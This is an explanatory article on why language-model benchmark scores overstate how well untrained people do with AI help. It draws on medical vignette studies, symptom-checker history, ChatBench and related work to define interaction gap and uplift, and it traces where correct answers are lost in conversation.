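# Why AI benchmark scores fall when untrained people supply the inputs, and how to test for it

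## What a benchmark score assumes about the person asking

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Testers usually measure a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, and report the share it gets right. The questions tend to come from professional examinations or subject specialists. Members of the public who take a medical, legal or technical problem to the same model have to write the question themselves and then make sense of the answer. A benchmark score therefore assumes that the person asking already knows which facts matter and how to put them.

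### The work that comes before the question

Medical benchmarks rely heavily on vignettes, which are short written cases used as test items. Professionals usually write them, and they tend to work backwards from the answer. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how medical experts wrote vignettes for Babylon Health, a British company with a chatbot that gave advice on symptoms. Each expert took one disease and wrote down the symptoms, history, age and sex of a patient who might plausibly have it. The company also told the experts to include symptoms the patient did not have if a doctor would be likely to ask about them. The paper's sample case, a 35-year-old man with hay fever, includes the absence of fever, chills and difficulty breathing, which few people with a stuffy nose would think to mention.

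A case from Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, shows how much an author can do for the reader. An examiner might write it like this:

> An adult with insulin-treated diabetes has been vomiting since last night and can keep little down. The patient is thirsty and tired, skipped an insulin dose because they weren't eating, and now has abdominal pain and abnormal breathing. What is the most likely diagnosis, and how urgently does the patient need care?

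The facts point to diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which acids build up in the blood because the body lacks insulin. In the script that Hua and colleagues used, the same patient opens with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". The second message adds that the vomiting began last night, along with the thirst and the tiredness. The patient doesn't mention a "sugar problem" and a skipped "shot" until the third message. The belly pain and the odd breathing come last, along with a plan to go to sleep.

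The examiner's version is a curated input, a test question whose relevant facts an expert has already selected, ordered and worded. The patient's messages represent lay input, which is what a person without training in the field writes when asking for help. To get from the patient's messages to the examiner's version, someone had to find out about the diabetes, turn "sugar problem" into a medical term, and connect the skipped dose to the vomiting. They also had to remove the patient's wrong guess of food poisoning, which could lead a model to give advice about bland food and fluids. The patient's opening message alone is an underspecified request, meaning that it lacks a fact needed for a correct answer. A model can still answer correctly through fact-finding, which means asking the user for the missing facts. The models that Hua and colleagues tested recognised the danger once the skipped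 insulin came up.

Physicians wrote the example, so its misspellings and slow release of facts reflect how doctors imagine a sick person types. A real patient with diabetes might well mention the disease in the first line or not mention it at all.

Doctors have long regarded the interview as the larger part of diagnosis. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one finally accepted. A model that reads a finished vignette is given the history that those doctors had to collect by interviewing the patient.

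Question writers in other fields work in much the same way. A law examiner might write that a tenant gave written notice on 3 March under a lease requiring two months' notice. The tenant might mention only that the landlord is keeping the deposit and ask whether that is allowed.

Testing with curated input still has advantages. Every model gets the same words, the correct answer is not in dispute, and a wrong answer can only come from a lack of knowledge or poor reasoning, not from something the patient forgot to say. Problems arise when people treat the score as a forecast of how well the public will do with the model.

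### Three scores and two differences

Checking that forecast takes more than one measurement. The model-alone score is the share of items a model gets right when testers give it the curated input directly. The person-alone score is the share people get right without the model. Some studies leave people to their own knowledge and others allow their usual sources, such as a search engine, so a person-alone score means little until the study specifies which. The assisted score is the share people get right when they use the model. Two subtractions follow:

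- interaction gap = model-alone score − assisted score
- uplift = assisted score − person-alone score

The figures below are invented. They suppose that testers try two models on the same cases with similar groups of people.

| | Model-alone | Person-alone | Assisted | Interaction gap | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 50% | 45 points | 10 points |
| Model B | 80% | 40% | 65% | 15 points | 25 points |

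A benchmark would rank Model A first, yet people do better with Model B. The gap is the model-alone score minus the score people get with the model, and uplift is the score people get with the model minus the person-alone score. Together they equal the model-alone score minus the person-alone score (55 points for A, 40 for B), so if those two scores are fixed, each point the gap shrinks adds a point of uplift. People with Model A still do better than people without it, so a model with a large gap can still be useful. Uplift can be negative when using a model leads people to give up answers they would have got right, and the gap can be negative when people catch mistakes that the model makes alone. All three scores must come from the same items, marked the same way. Researchers who study dangerous uses of AI also use "uplift" to mean how much a model adds to what somebody could do towards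 a harmful end without it.

The best-known measurement of an interaction gap comes from a randomised trial at the University of Oxford with 1,298 members of the public. Hua and colleagues report that the models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a gap of more than 60 percentage points. (*SymptomAI*, by Breda, Yousif and colleagues in 2026, gives the first figure as 94.5%.) The trial used models from 2024, which much stronger ones have since replaced, so it is better evidence that a gap this large can occur than of how large the gap is today.

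### The same problem before language models

Researchers ran into a version of this more than fifty years ago, with far simpler programs. In 1971 a group in Leeds tried out a computer system on 304 patients who had come to hospital with acute abdominal pain. Hasman, in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, explains that it chose among seven diagnoses by Bayes' rule, which for a disease D and a set of findings F can be written as

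P(D | F) ∝ P(D) × P(F | D)

A disease is more probable the more common it is among arriving patients and the more often patients with it show these findings. The group took both quantities from real patients' records. The program's first choice matched the final diagnosis in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient.

However, the findings came from a registrar (a hospital doctor well into specialist training) who had examined the patient. The Leeds group had also checked whether doctors agreed on each item, dropped the items they read differently, defined the rest precisely, and designed a form for recording them. The input was therefore about as close to curated as findings from a real patient can be.

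Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, then tested the program in eight hospitals. Its first choice was right in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases where doctors used it and the final diagnosis was known. Including the cases that doctors had thought too obvious to enter raised the figure to a little over 70%. They considered the difference from Leeds understandable because registrars had taken part in the original study and more junior doctors in the new one.

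The junior doctors' diagnoses still improved after the system arrived, even though the program's own accuracy had fallen by more than 20 points. The first doctor to see each patient made the correct diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the system arrived and in 65.3% afterwards, although the comparison is between different patients in different years. In the hospitals that tried the parts of the system separately, the structured form alone raised accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%, and the form and computer together raised it to 64.8%. More than half of that improvement came with a paper form that prompted doctors to collect the right facts.

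Later results were worse. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, compared an abdominal pain program with clinicians in 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48–59% of cases and an amended version in 56–62%, while the clinicians stayed at 65%. Sutton concluded that such systems had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

The people supplying the findings were only part of the problem. Hasman points out that hospitals differ in which patients family doctors send them, which changes P(D). He also notes that doctors in different places understood the same terms differently, which changes P(F | D) and could make the program dangerous to use. Only the second difference concerns the person describing the case. The old studies do not separate the two, so it is unknown how much each contributed to the fall from 91.8%. The findings used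 in the Leeds program came from doctors, whoever typed them in, and even doctors' differences in wording caused problems.

Symptom checkers are websites and apps where untrained people enter their own symptoms and receive possible diagnoses and advice on how urgently to seek care, but tests of these tools have mostly left those people out. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* describes the first systematic study, from 2015, in which an unrelated researcher entered 45 vignettes taken from textbooks and other medical sources. Most later studies have followed the same procedure. Even with a researcher entering the symptoms, the 23 checkers in the 2015 study gave the correct diagnosis in only 34% of 770 evaluations, according to the review *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*.

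In *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021) had a non-clinical researcher, rather than a clinician, run 50 vignettes through each system. But a layperson who copies from a prepared case doesn't have to decide what to report. The five-year follow-up *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* acknowledges that vignette studies, itself included, might overestimate accuracy for this reason, and cites an experiment in which laypeople showed little agreement in what they entered.

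In 2018, a test of Babylon's diagnostic system led to a public dispute over who enters the facts. Razzaki and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company, had general practitioners play the patients in 100 cases. They write that they chose doctors over actors because they put accurate interpretation of the vignette above "the realism of a layperson". The system included the right condition in its list of possibilities in 80.0% of cases, compared with an average of 83.9% for seven doctors who questioned the same role-players.

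This test was harder than the earlier ones in one respect, because each vignette separated what the patient says at the start, what he or she volunteers when asked an open question, and what comes out only under direct questioning. The man with hay fever begins with "I've been sneezing and have a stuffy nose", and the system had to find out the rest. Babylon also tried its system on examination material for general practitioners. When the system received all the information at once, its top three conditions included the right one in 13 of 15 cases (86.7%). When it received only the main complaint and whatever it asked about directly, they did so in 27 of 36 (75.0%). Babylon publicised a score of 81%, which matches the average of the two percentages. The two sets contained different cases and were far too small to be strong evidence, but one would expect a drop if the system sometimes failed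 to ask for a fact it needed.

Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics, objected in *Paper Review* (2018) that an intermediary listened to the person playing the patient and entered what they heard in terms that Babylon's system recognised. The intermediary may at times have had to make a clinical inference to find a matching term, and the study did not measure the intermediary's contribution. Coiera also noticed that the result depended on one weak doctor, without whom the human average was better on every measure in the main comparison.

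In November, Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018) took the argument to a medical journal in *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*. Digital Health's *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018) quotes their complaint that doctors rather than "lay users" had entered the data, and their view that the system might do significantly worse than doctors in realistic conditions. Babylon's chief scientist replied that the company had never meant to show superiority "in natural settings", that the paper itself called for larger studies with real patients, and that such a study was under way.

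The critics were right on the narrow point, and the reply did not contest it. But neither side had any figures for what happens when laypeople type in the information themselves. Four years later, Fraser, Cohan and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, still found little evidence on how accurate these tools are when patients with urgent conditions use them directly. Researchers have since tested language models with actual patients and reported some encouraging results, including in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026).

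## Deciding which claim the test has to support

Babylon and its critics were partly arguing about different claims. The same thing often happens in arguments about language models, because people use a single score to support any of four claims.

| Claim | Quantity to measure | Comparison | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can answer a well-posed question | Model-alone score on curated input | A pass mark set in advance, or experts answering the same items | A score below the mark, even when the model has room to reason |
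| The model can get what it needs from an ordinary person | Interaction gap, plus how often the model gives the user the right answer | The same model given the curated input | Users have the missing facts, but the model often fails to get them and answers wrongly |
| People do better with the model than with what they would otherwise use | Uplift | Similar people, assigned at random to their usual sources | No uplift, in a study large enough to detect a useful one |
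| Nobody could get a given result from the model | The best result that capability elicitation produces | Skilled people with time, tools and a reason to succeed | One success that others can repeat |

Capability elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model can give. It matters when developers claim that nobody could get a given result from a model, a claim they make mostly about dangerous capabilities. Because the claim covers every possible user, failed attempts support it only to the extent that the people trying were skilled and persistent. The average result of ordinary users has little bearing on it.

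Testers can easily mismeasure whether a model can get the information it needs from an ordinary person. If a user who already knows the subject answers correctly after a useless conversation, the assisted score overstates the model's ability. Testers therefore also need to record what the model had told the user by the end of the conversation.

### ChatBench

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) collected model-alone, person-alone and assisted scores for the same 396 exam questions. The questions come from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and cover mathematics at three levels, conceptual physics and moral reasoning. It tested two models: GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, and Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller one.

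The researchers preregistered the main study, which means they fixed their analysis in advance. They recruited 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with one of the two models, chosen at random. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to one of two conditions. People in the "answer-first" condition tried each of the nine questions alone before opening the chat, while those in the "direct-to-AI" condition could start chatting at once. Participants received five dollars, plus ten cents for each correct answer.

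Chang and colleagues tested the models alone in two main ways, usually collecting 50 answers per question. Letter-only testing, which many leaderboards use, requires the model to reply with a single letter. Free-text testing gives the model the question and the answer options and lets it respond in any form, and GPT-4o then extracts its answer. On elementary mathematics, Llama scored 43% in letter-only testing and 88% in free-text testing. A tester who saw only the lower score would badly underestimate what the model can do, and even more so what a skilled user could get from it.

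The table gives free-text scores for the models alone and direct-to-AI scores for people using them. The person-alone scores differ between the models because different people used each one.

| Subject | GPT-4o: person-alone | GPT-4o: model-alone | GPT-4o: assisted | Llama: person-alone | Llama: model-alone | Llama: assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78% | 99% | 92% | 81% | 88% | 86% |
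| High school maths | 41% | 85% | 70% | 45% | 64% | 62% |
| College maths | 28% | 73% | 52% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% | 97% | 84% | 46% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral reasoning | 73% | 72% | 79% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

Llama's results on moral reasoning show why it matters which claim a test is meant to support. People using the model scored 23 points above the model alone but 7 points below people working without it. The first comparison gives a negative interaction gap, which makes the conversations look successful. But the 7-point difference is small enough to be chance, so the safest reading is that Llama gave people no detectable help on these questions. In college mathematics, people using GPT-4o scored 21 points below the model alone (the interaction gap) but 24 points above people working without it (the uplift).

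Letter-only scores differed from the assisted score by an average of 21 percentage points across the ten pairs of subject and model, and free-text scores differed by 10. So about half of the benchmark's apparent failure came from how testers usually put questions to the model, before any user was involved.

Free-text scores were still poor at predicting which questions people would get right with a model's help. The correlation across questions was about 0.45, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is none. Each question had a limited number of human answers, and the resulting noise lowers the correlation, but Chang and colleagues calculated that noise alone would have lowered it only to between 0.88 and 0.94. Adding the person-alone score to the prediction raised the correlation only to 0.55 in the answer-first condition and 0.63 in the direct-to-AI condition.

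### Why the difference between the models shrank

GPT-4o beat Llama by an average of 25 points when the models worked alone in free text. When people used them, the lead fell to 9 points in the direct-to-AI condition and 5 points in the answer-first condition. On elementary mathematics in the answer-first condition, people scored 90% with either model.

The scores of strong and weak models move closer together for two reasons. Users often leave something out or ask a slightly different question, which lowers a strong model's score more because it had more correct answers to lose. Users also catch errors, and a weak model makes more of them. Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the conversations. In only 34% of them, the user entered something close to the original question, received an answer and submitted it, which is roughly the process a benchmark represents.

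They then looked at more than 300 conversations in which people using GPT-4o got a question wrong, even though GPT-4o had answered it correctly every time on its own when given the full question. In 36% of these conversations, GPT-4o gave the correct answer but the user submitted a different one. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. The user's first real message differed from the original question in 69% of the conversations, often because it left out a fact needed to solve a mathematics problem.

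Users also chose the correct answer on some questions that a model working alone got right less than 10% of the time. In nearly half of these conversations, the model had given the right answer. Some of the other correct choices must have been lucky guesses among the options, but users were much more likely to overrule a wrong answer from Llama than one from GPT-4o. The conversations in which the model gave the right answer are also evidence against treating a near-zero benchmark score as proof that nobody could get the answer out of the model.

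The ranking of two models could even reverse if users' ambiguous inputs lowered the stronger model's score by more than its extra knowledge raised it, or if its mistakes were harder to spot. ChatBench found no such reversal, as GPT-4o's users did at least as well as Llama's in every subject.

ChatBench participants could see the whole question, including the answer options, and an examiner had already picked out the facts. The test therefore leaves out the problem of not knowing which facts matter, such as the skipped insulin in the earlier example. The loss might be larger when people have to select the facts themselves. On the other hand, the researchers disabled copying and pasting because they reasoned that people with a problem of their own usually have nothing to paste. Someone who pasted the full question would have received roughly the free-text result. People with a problem of their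 own also have more at stake than ten cents, so it is hard to say how large the loss would be for them.

### A simulated user trained on the conversations

Recruiting hundreds of people for every new model is expensive, so Chang and colleagues also built a simulated user by instructing a language model, GPT-4o, to play the person who needs help. The simulated user receives the exam question, writes an opening message, and after each reply either writes another message or chooses an answer.

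Without further training, this simulated user made too few mistakes and overestimated how well people would do. Across questions, its results correlated with real people's at 0.41 when it talked to GPT-4o and 0.39 when it talked to Llama. The researchers then trained it on the real conversations about 60% of the questions and tested it on the remaining 40%, and the correlations rose to 0.63 and 0.65.

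The improvement is real, but for Llama the trained simulation did only slightly better than free-text testing with no user, which reached 0.61 on the held-out questions. For GPT-4o the simulation did clearly better, at 0.63 compared with 0.49. The training conversations also came from the same recruits, subjects and models as the test, so these results don't show whether the simulated user would predict results for a new model or for people describing their own problems.

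### Separating what people know from how well they use a model

An assisted score mixes the user's knowledge of the subject with his or her skill at working with the model. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the ChatBench data to separate the two. Their model gives person i one ability for working alone, θᵢ, and another for working with AI, κᵢ. Question j has a difficulty βⱼ, and γⱼ is the amount by which that difficulty changes when a model is available. The probability of a correct answer is then

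alone: P = σ(θᵢ − βⱼ)

with AI: P = σ(κᵢ − βⱼ − γⱼ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance.

As an invented example, suppose a question has β = 0.5 and γ = 0. Ann has θ = 1 and κ = 1.5, so her chance of answering correctly is 62% alone and 73% with the chatbot. Ben has θ = 0 and κ = 2, so his chance is 38% alone and 82% with the chatbot. Ann knows more about the subject but Ben gets more out of the chatbot, so a statistical model with only one ability per person could not represent them both.

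The version with two abilities predicted unseen answers clearly better than the version with one. Riedl and Weidmann estimate the correlation between the abilities at 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.54, but most people answered only three solo questions. Among those who answered six, the correlation was 0.64, so the abilities look distinct, though how distinct is much less certain. Testers who want to know how the public will do with a model therefore can't match recruits to the public on subject knowledge alone. Recruits who are unusually good with chatbots will make the model look better than it will be in ordinary use.

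They estimate that people gained 24 points from GPT-4o and 16 from Llama. Riedl and Weidmann's 2025 version estimated gains of 29 and 23. People with less ability gained more, and the variance in ability across people fell from 1.39 when they worked alone to 0.58 when they worked with a model. Part of this is a ceiling effect, since someone who already gets most questions right has little room to improve.

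To explain why some people do better with AI, Riedl and Weidmann had GPT-4.1 rate each user's messages for signs of theory of mind, the capacity to work out what someone else knows or intends. Users with higher ratings performed better with AI, while the link with solo performance was not clearly different from zero. This evidence is fairly weak, because the 95% interval for the extra effect with AI runs from 0.02 to 1.26, and a clear message may get a better reply whatever its writer was thinking. The rating instructions also give "stomach hurts sharp pain" as an example of low theory of mind. Many untrained people write like that, so the rating may partly measure how closely a user writes like an expert.

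They conclude more broadly that people and models together achieve more than either would alone. For GPT-4o, this depends on which model-alone score one uses. They report model-alone scores of 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama, which match ChatBench's letter-only results. The free-text scores average about 87% and 64% over the 396 questions. People using GPT-4o got about 78% right, which is above its letter-only score but below its free-text score. People using Llama got between 69% and 73% right, which is better than Llama alone on either measure and better than people alone.

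The choice of score also affects their finding that people improved on questions "the AI could not solve alone", because they used letter-only results to identify those questions. In another of their analyses, which uses free-text scores, the pair scored 4.6 points above the more accurate partner on questions that both the person and the model would probably get wrong. That is better evidence that conversation can produce something new, although the effect is small.

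### Whether stronger models make these results obsolete

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b date from 2024, and current models are far stronger, so results like ChatBench's may describe a problem that has since gone away. These results can't support claims about whether a current model can answer a well-posed question, or about what nobody could get from it, because an old model's score doesn't show what a new one can do. For the two claims about ordinary users, the relevance of older results depends on how much of a model's improvement reaches those users.

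Some evidence suggests the interaction gap will grow. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older systems. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Working together improved results when the person was the stronger partner and worsened them when the AI was. In one example from MIT Sloan, people classified bird images with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%.

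*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a similar pattern mathematically. A person using AI outperforms both partners only if the AI's capability, τ_A, falls between two thresholds:

τ_aug < τ_A < τ_auto

Below the lower threshold, people lose more by misusing weak advice than they gain from it. Above the upper threshold, the AI does better alone. The range between the thresholds narrows as the person's information overlaps more with the AI's, and if the overlap is small, there is no lower threshold. The ChatBench results fit this reasonably well. Participants working with Llama, which was close to their own level, did better than they or Llama did alone. GPT-4o was well above their level, and participants working with it did worse than GPT-4o alone.

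*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tests the objection most directly. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, either alone or with one of 13 models, and expert graders marked the work out of seven. On analytical and writing tasks, the models' unaided work improved by about half a point for each tenfold increase in training computation, and the best models averaged above 6. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, with no detectable difference between those using weak and strong models. Participants using AI improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse, even though a grade of 5 would have doubled their pay.

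Yet better models did help these workers. Each year of progress cut the time they took by about 8%, which measuring quality alone would not have shown. Merali's participants were professionals with their own views on how a report should look. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a rash is serious has less reason to rewrite the answer, so more of a strong model's advantage might remain.

Riedl and Weidmann's analysis also suggests that better model answers alone will not prevent every loss in accuracy. They estimate that using GPT-4o turned a right answer into a wrong one in 8.6% of cases, and that most of these cases (5.6 percentage points) involved questions the model got right by itself.

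Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, obtained a more encouraging result. They asked 112 people without flying experience nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. Each person had an assistant that retrieved passages from the manual and answered with a small, medium or large Llama model. At every model size, people using the assistant did better than the assistant did when it received the original question once, so the interaction gap was negative. However, participants could also read the manual themselves, and no group worked without the assistant, so the study cannot show uplift.

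None of these experiments used messages that people had written about their own problems. Potts and Sudhof (2026) come closer in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*. They took 2,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, each with a single message from a real user. They then had newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the same messages. An AI annotator found substantially fewer failures in the new replies. This is good evidence that newer models handle the public's own wording better, at least in their first reply.

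Potts and Sudhof also found that most of the remaining failures were "invisible", meaning that the user gave no sign of a problem. For the new replies, this is largely a result of the study's design, because the users had written their only message years earlier and could not react. The comparison therefore cannot show whether they would have noticed a bad answer or acted correctly on a good one.

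## Finding where the correct answer is lost

In about a third of the failed ChatBench conversations, the user received the right answer but submitted a different one. In the rest, no clear right answer appeared. A more knowledgeable model would not have helped users who already had the right answer, and those who never saw a clear one would not have gained from trusting the model more. Raising an assisted score therefore requires finding the step at which correct answers are lost.

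### The chain as a calculation

Suppose the correct answer depends on one fact, such as the skipped insulin. The person may notice the fact and mention it unprompted. If not, the model may ask for it, and the person may then supply it. The model answers with or without the fact. The person then has to understand the answer, choose it over their own idea, and follow it. Each step has a probability that depends on what happened before. The probabilities here are invented.

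| Step | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The person volunteers the fact | v | 0.60 |
| The model asks for it, if the person has not volunteered it | a | 0.30 |
| The person supplies it, if asked | g | 0.80 |
| The model is right, if it has the fact | c₁ | 0.95 |
| The model is right, if it lacks the fact | c₀ | 0.30 |
| The person follows the answer, if it is right | f | 0.70 |

The assisted score follows in three lines:

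P(fact arrives) = v + (1 − v) × a × g = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 69.6%

P(model is right) = 0.696 × 0.95 + 0.304 × 0.30 = 75.2%

P(person ends up right) = 0.752 × 0.70 = 52.7%

The model-alone score on the curated input would be 95%, so the interaction gap is about 42 points. Two of the values, v and f, combine smaller steps. Volunteering a fact means noticing it and then mentioning it, so v = P(notices) × P(mentions | notices). The other value is f = P(understands) × P(keeps | understands) × P(follows | keeps). If each of these three steps succeeds 89% of the time, f is about 70%.

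Changing one value at a time gives a rough idea of what each repair would be worth:

| Change | Fact arrives | Model is right | Person ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 75.2% | 52.7% |
| The model is always right when it has the fact | 69.6% | 78.7% | 55.1% |
| The model asks 90% of the time | 88.8% | 87.7% | 61.4% |
| People follow right answers 90% of the time | 69.6% | 75.2% | 67.7% |
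| The model asks, and people follow, 90% of the time | 88.8% | 87.7% | 78.9% |

A perfect benchmark score would add only 2.4 points for these users. But the ranking of the repairs depends on the invented values. If people volunteered the fact 95% of the time, for example, asking for it more often would hardly help.

Some people reject a wrong answer from the model and get the case right themselves, which the simple version leaves out. If they do so 20% of the time when the model is wrong, the assisted score rises to 57.6%. A repair that makes people follow right answers more often may also make them follow wrong ones more often.

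The calculation also assumes that people who fail at one step are as likely as anyone else to succeed at the others. Someone who doesn't realise that a skipped injection matters may also misunderstand the advice about it, in which case better questions would help less than the table suggests. Real cases often depend on several facts, and a fact may help the model less if it arrives late than if it is in the first message.

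### Whether the fact reaches the model

The experience of people who go to court without a lawyer suggests how the first step fails. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites a survey in which American judges and court clerks complained of filings that omitted material information or buried the important facts in a long narrative. It also cites a mock online court experiment in which laypeople and lawyers wrote up claims from the same facts. The laypeople were less effective at reporting the legally relevant details, although there were exceptions in both directions. Since they had been given the facts, at least part of the problem was knowing which ones to include.

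Many requests to chatbots have similar omissions. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, analysed 5,000 queries to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. They then took 250 complete queries and removed information in two stages. For example, they removed the word "summarize" from a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications, then reduced the request to "Help me work on this article".

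On the barest versions, GPT-5.4 asked a question before answering in 10.8% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 3.6%. The rates were mostly lower when only the purpose was missing, but guessing is more reasonable in that case, because someone who wants five bullet points on an article's economic implications probably wants a summary.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, found a higher rate with a different kind of omission. They removed the person or thing being asked about from 142 factual questions, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five models with downloadable weights asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. The researchers had told the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and kept step-by-step reasoning to a minimum, which may have discouraged the models from asking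 for clarification.

When the models did answer, their error rate rose from 39.1% on the full questions to 52.0% on the shortened ones. But the share of all prompts that received a wrong answer fell slightly, from 38.5% to 34.5%. The share that received a right answer fell from 59.9% to 31.8%, mainly because the models asked for the missing name, which a real user could have supplied. A test that ends after one reply would count those cases as failures.

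Raters can easily mistake a request for clarification for an incorrect answer. The two raters in this study agreed closely, yet both had made this mistake many times. Sadi and colleagues found the problem in a later audit and reclassified 247 replies.

Of the two older papers often cited as evidence that models guess when they should ask, only one measures anything like that. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied the standing instructions developers write for applications such as a travel adviser. They drew up 60 plausible requirements, left some out of each set of instructions, and checked whether the output still met the omitted ones. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement almost every time.

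That 41.1% is the rate at which models guess successfully, although Lou and Shin cite it as the share of cases in which models fill in missing facts and go ahead with an answer. It is therefore evidence about c₀, the chance of being right without the fact. The rate was 70.7% for unstated requirements about format and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as a warning about the weather. A decisive medical fact is more like the weather warning, since it matters only for some of the people who ask.

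*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring whether models hold back. It tested 20 models on questions that have no definite answer as written, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose is per kilogram and the dog's weight isn't given. A model passed if it withheld a definite answer, whether by asking for more information, expressing doubt or pointing out the gap. On MediQ, a set of medical cases with facts removed, the models almost never held back. Larger models were barely better. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning held back 24% less often on average than their counterparts without that training, and they sometimes expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

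Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured separately how often models detect that information is missing and how often they abstain from answering. The models abstained on only 18.6–41.4% of underspecified questions. Even after some training on such questions, one model detected the missing information in 77.8% of cases but abstained in 63.6%. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) describes the same pattern, and uses a short reminder that the model may abstain to elicit the judgement it otherwise overrides. So part of the failure is a tendency to answer, which should be easier to change than an inability to detect missing information.

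More recent models still leave many expected questions unasked. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) had 20 models hold consultations with simulated patients and scored how much of the expected questioning each model covered. Scores ranged from about 40 to 62 out of 100. GPT-6 Astra scored 59 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 60. MiniMax M3 scored highest, although it had the lowest average across the five kinds of task in the comparison. GPT-6 Sol scored 41 on questioning but 98.5 on meeting patients' stated needs, so finding out what people have left unsaid is evidently a separate skill from responding to their requests.

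The result also depended on the simulated patient. With the medical facts held constant, the models obtained a larger share of them, by 15.9 points, from an informed, forthcoming patient than from an uninformed, private one who was in a hurry. These patients differ in several ways, so it isn't clear how much of the gap is due to the patient's knowledge.

### When the facts arrive in pieces

A model can answer worse when it receives the facts it needs over several messages than when it receives them all at once. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces. One example is a mathematics problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. The simulated user first asks how long it will take Jay to be ready, then reveals at most one more piece per message. A model that answers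 before the user mentions melting will give three hours instead of the correct five.

Fifteen models lost 39% of their score on average when the instructions came this way. Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, so Laban and Hayashi ran a control in which the model received all the reworded pieces as a list in one message. The models kept 95.1% of their original score, so most of the loss came from spreading the instruction over several messages. The models tended to guess at missing details, propose full solutions too early, and then rely on their earlier mistakes.

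The models mainly became less consistent. Their performance in their best runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Running each case only once is therefore a poor way to judge how a model performs in conversation.

The models in that experiment are now old, but later work has found the same weakness in other settings. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that the drop persists when the system can look up documents. Splitting the question also does harm of its own in that setting, because the changed wording alters which documents the search finds. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training a model on its own answers to complete instructions can close much of the gap. The test sets had only about 100 instructions per task, but the improvement appeared in five models.

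In these experiments, the simulated user eventually supplies every fact, whether or not the model asks. This loss is therefore in addition to any loss from facts that users never mention. In the worked example, it would lower c₁ for people who mention the decisive fact late.

### What people do with the answer

Long replies can make a right answer hard to find. Hua and colleagues typed the opening message of their vomiting patient into ChatGPT (GPT-5.5). It replied with possible causes, advice about fluids and bland food, warning signs, and only then four questions. The third was about age and major medical conditions, and a sick person could easily close the chat before reaching it. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a reply about dizziness combines self-care advice, a conditional warning to seek urgent care and a request for more information. Each part is reasonable,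 but a layperson may not be able to tell what to do now.

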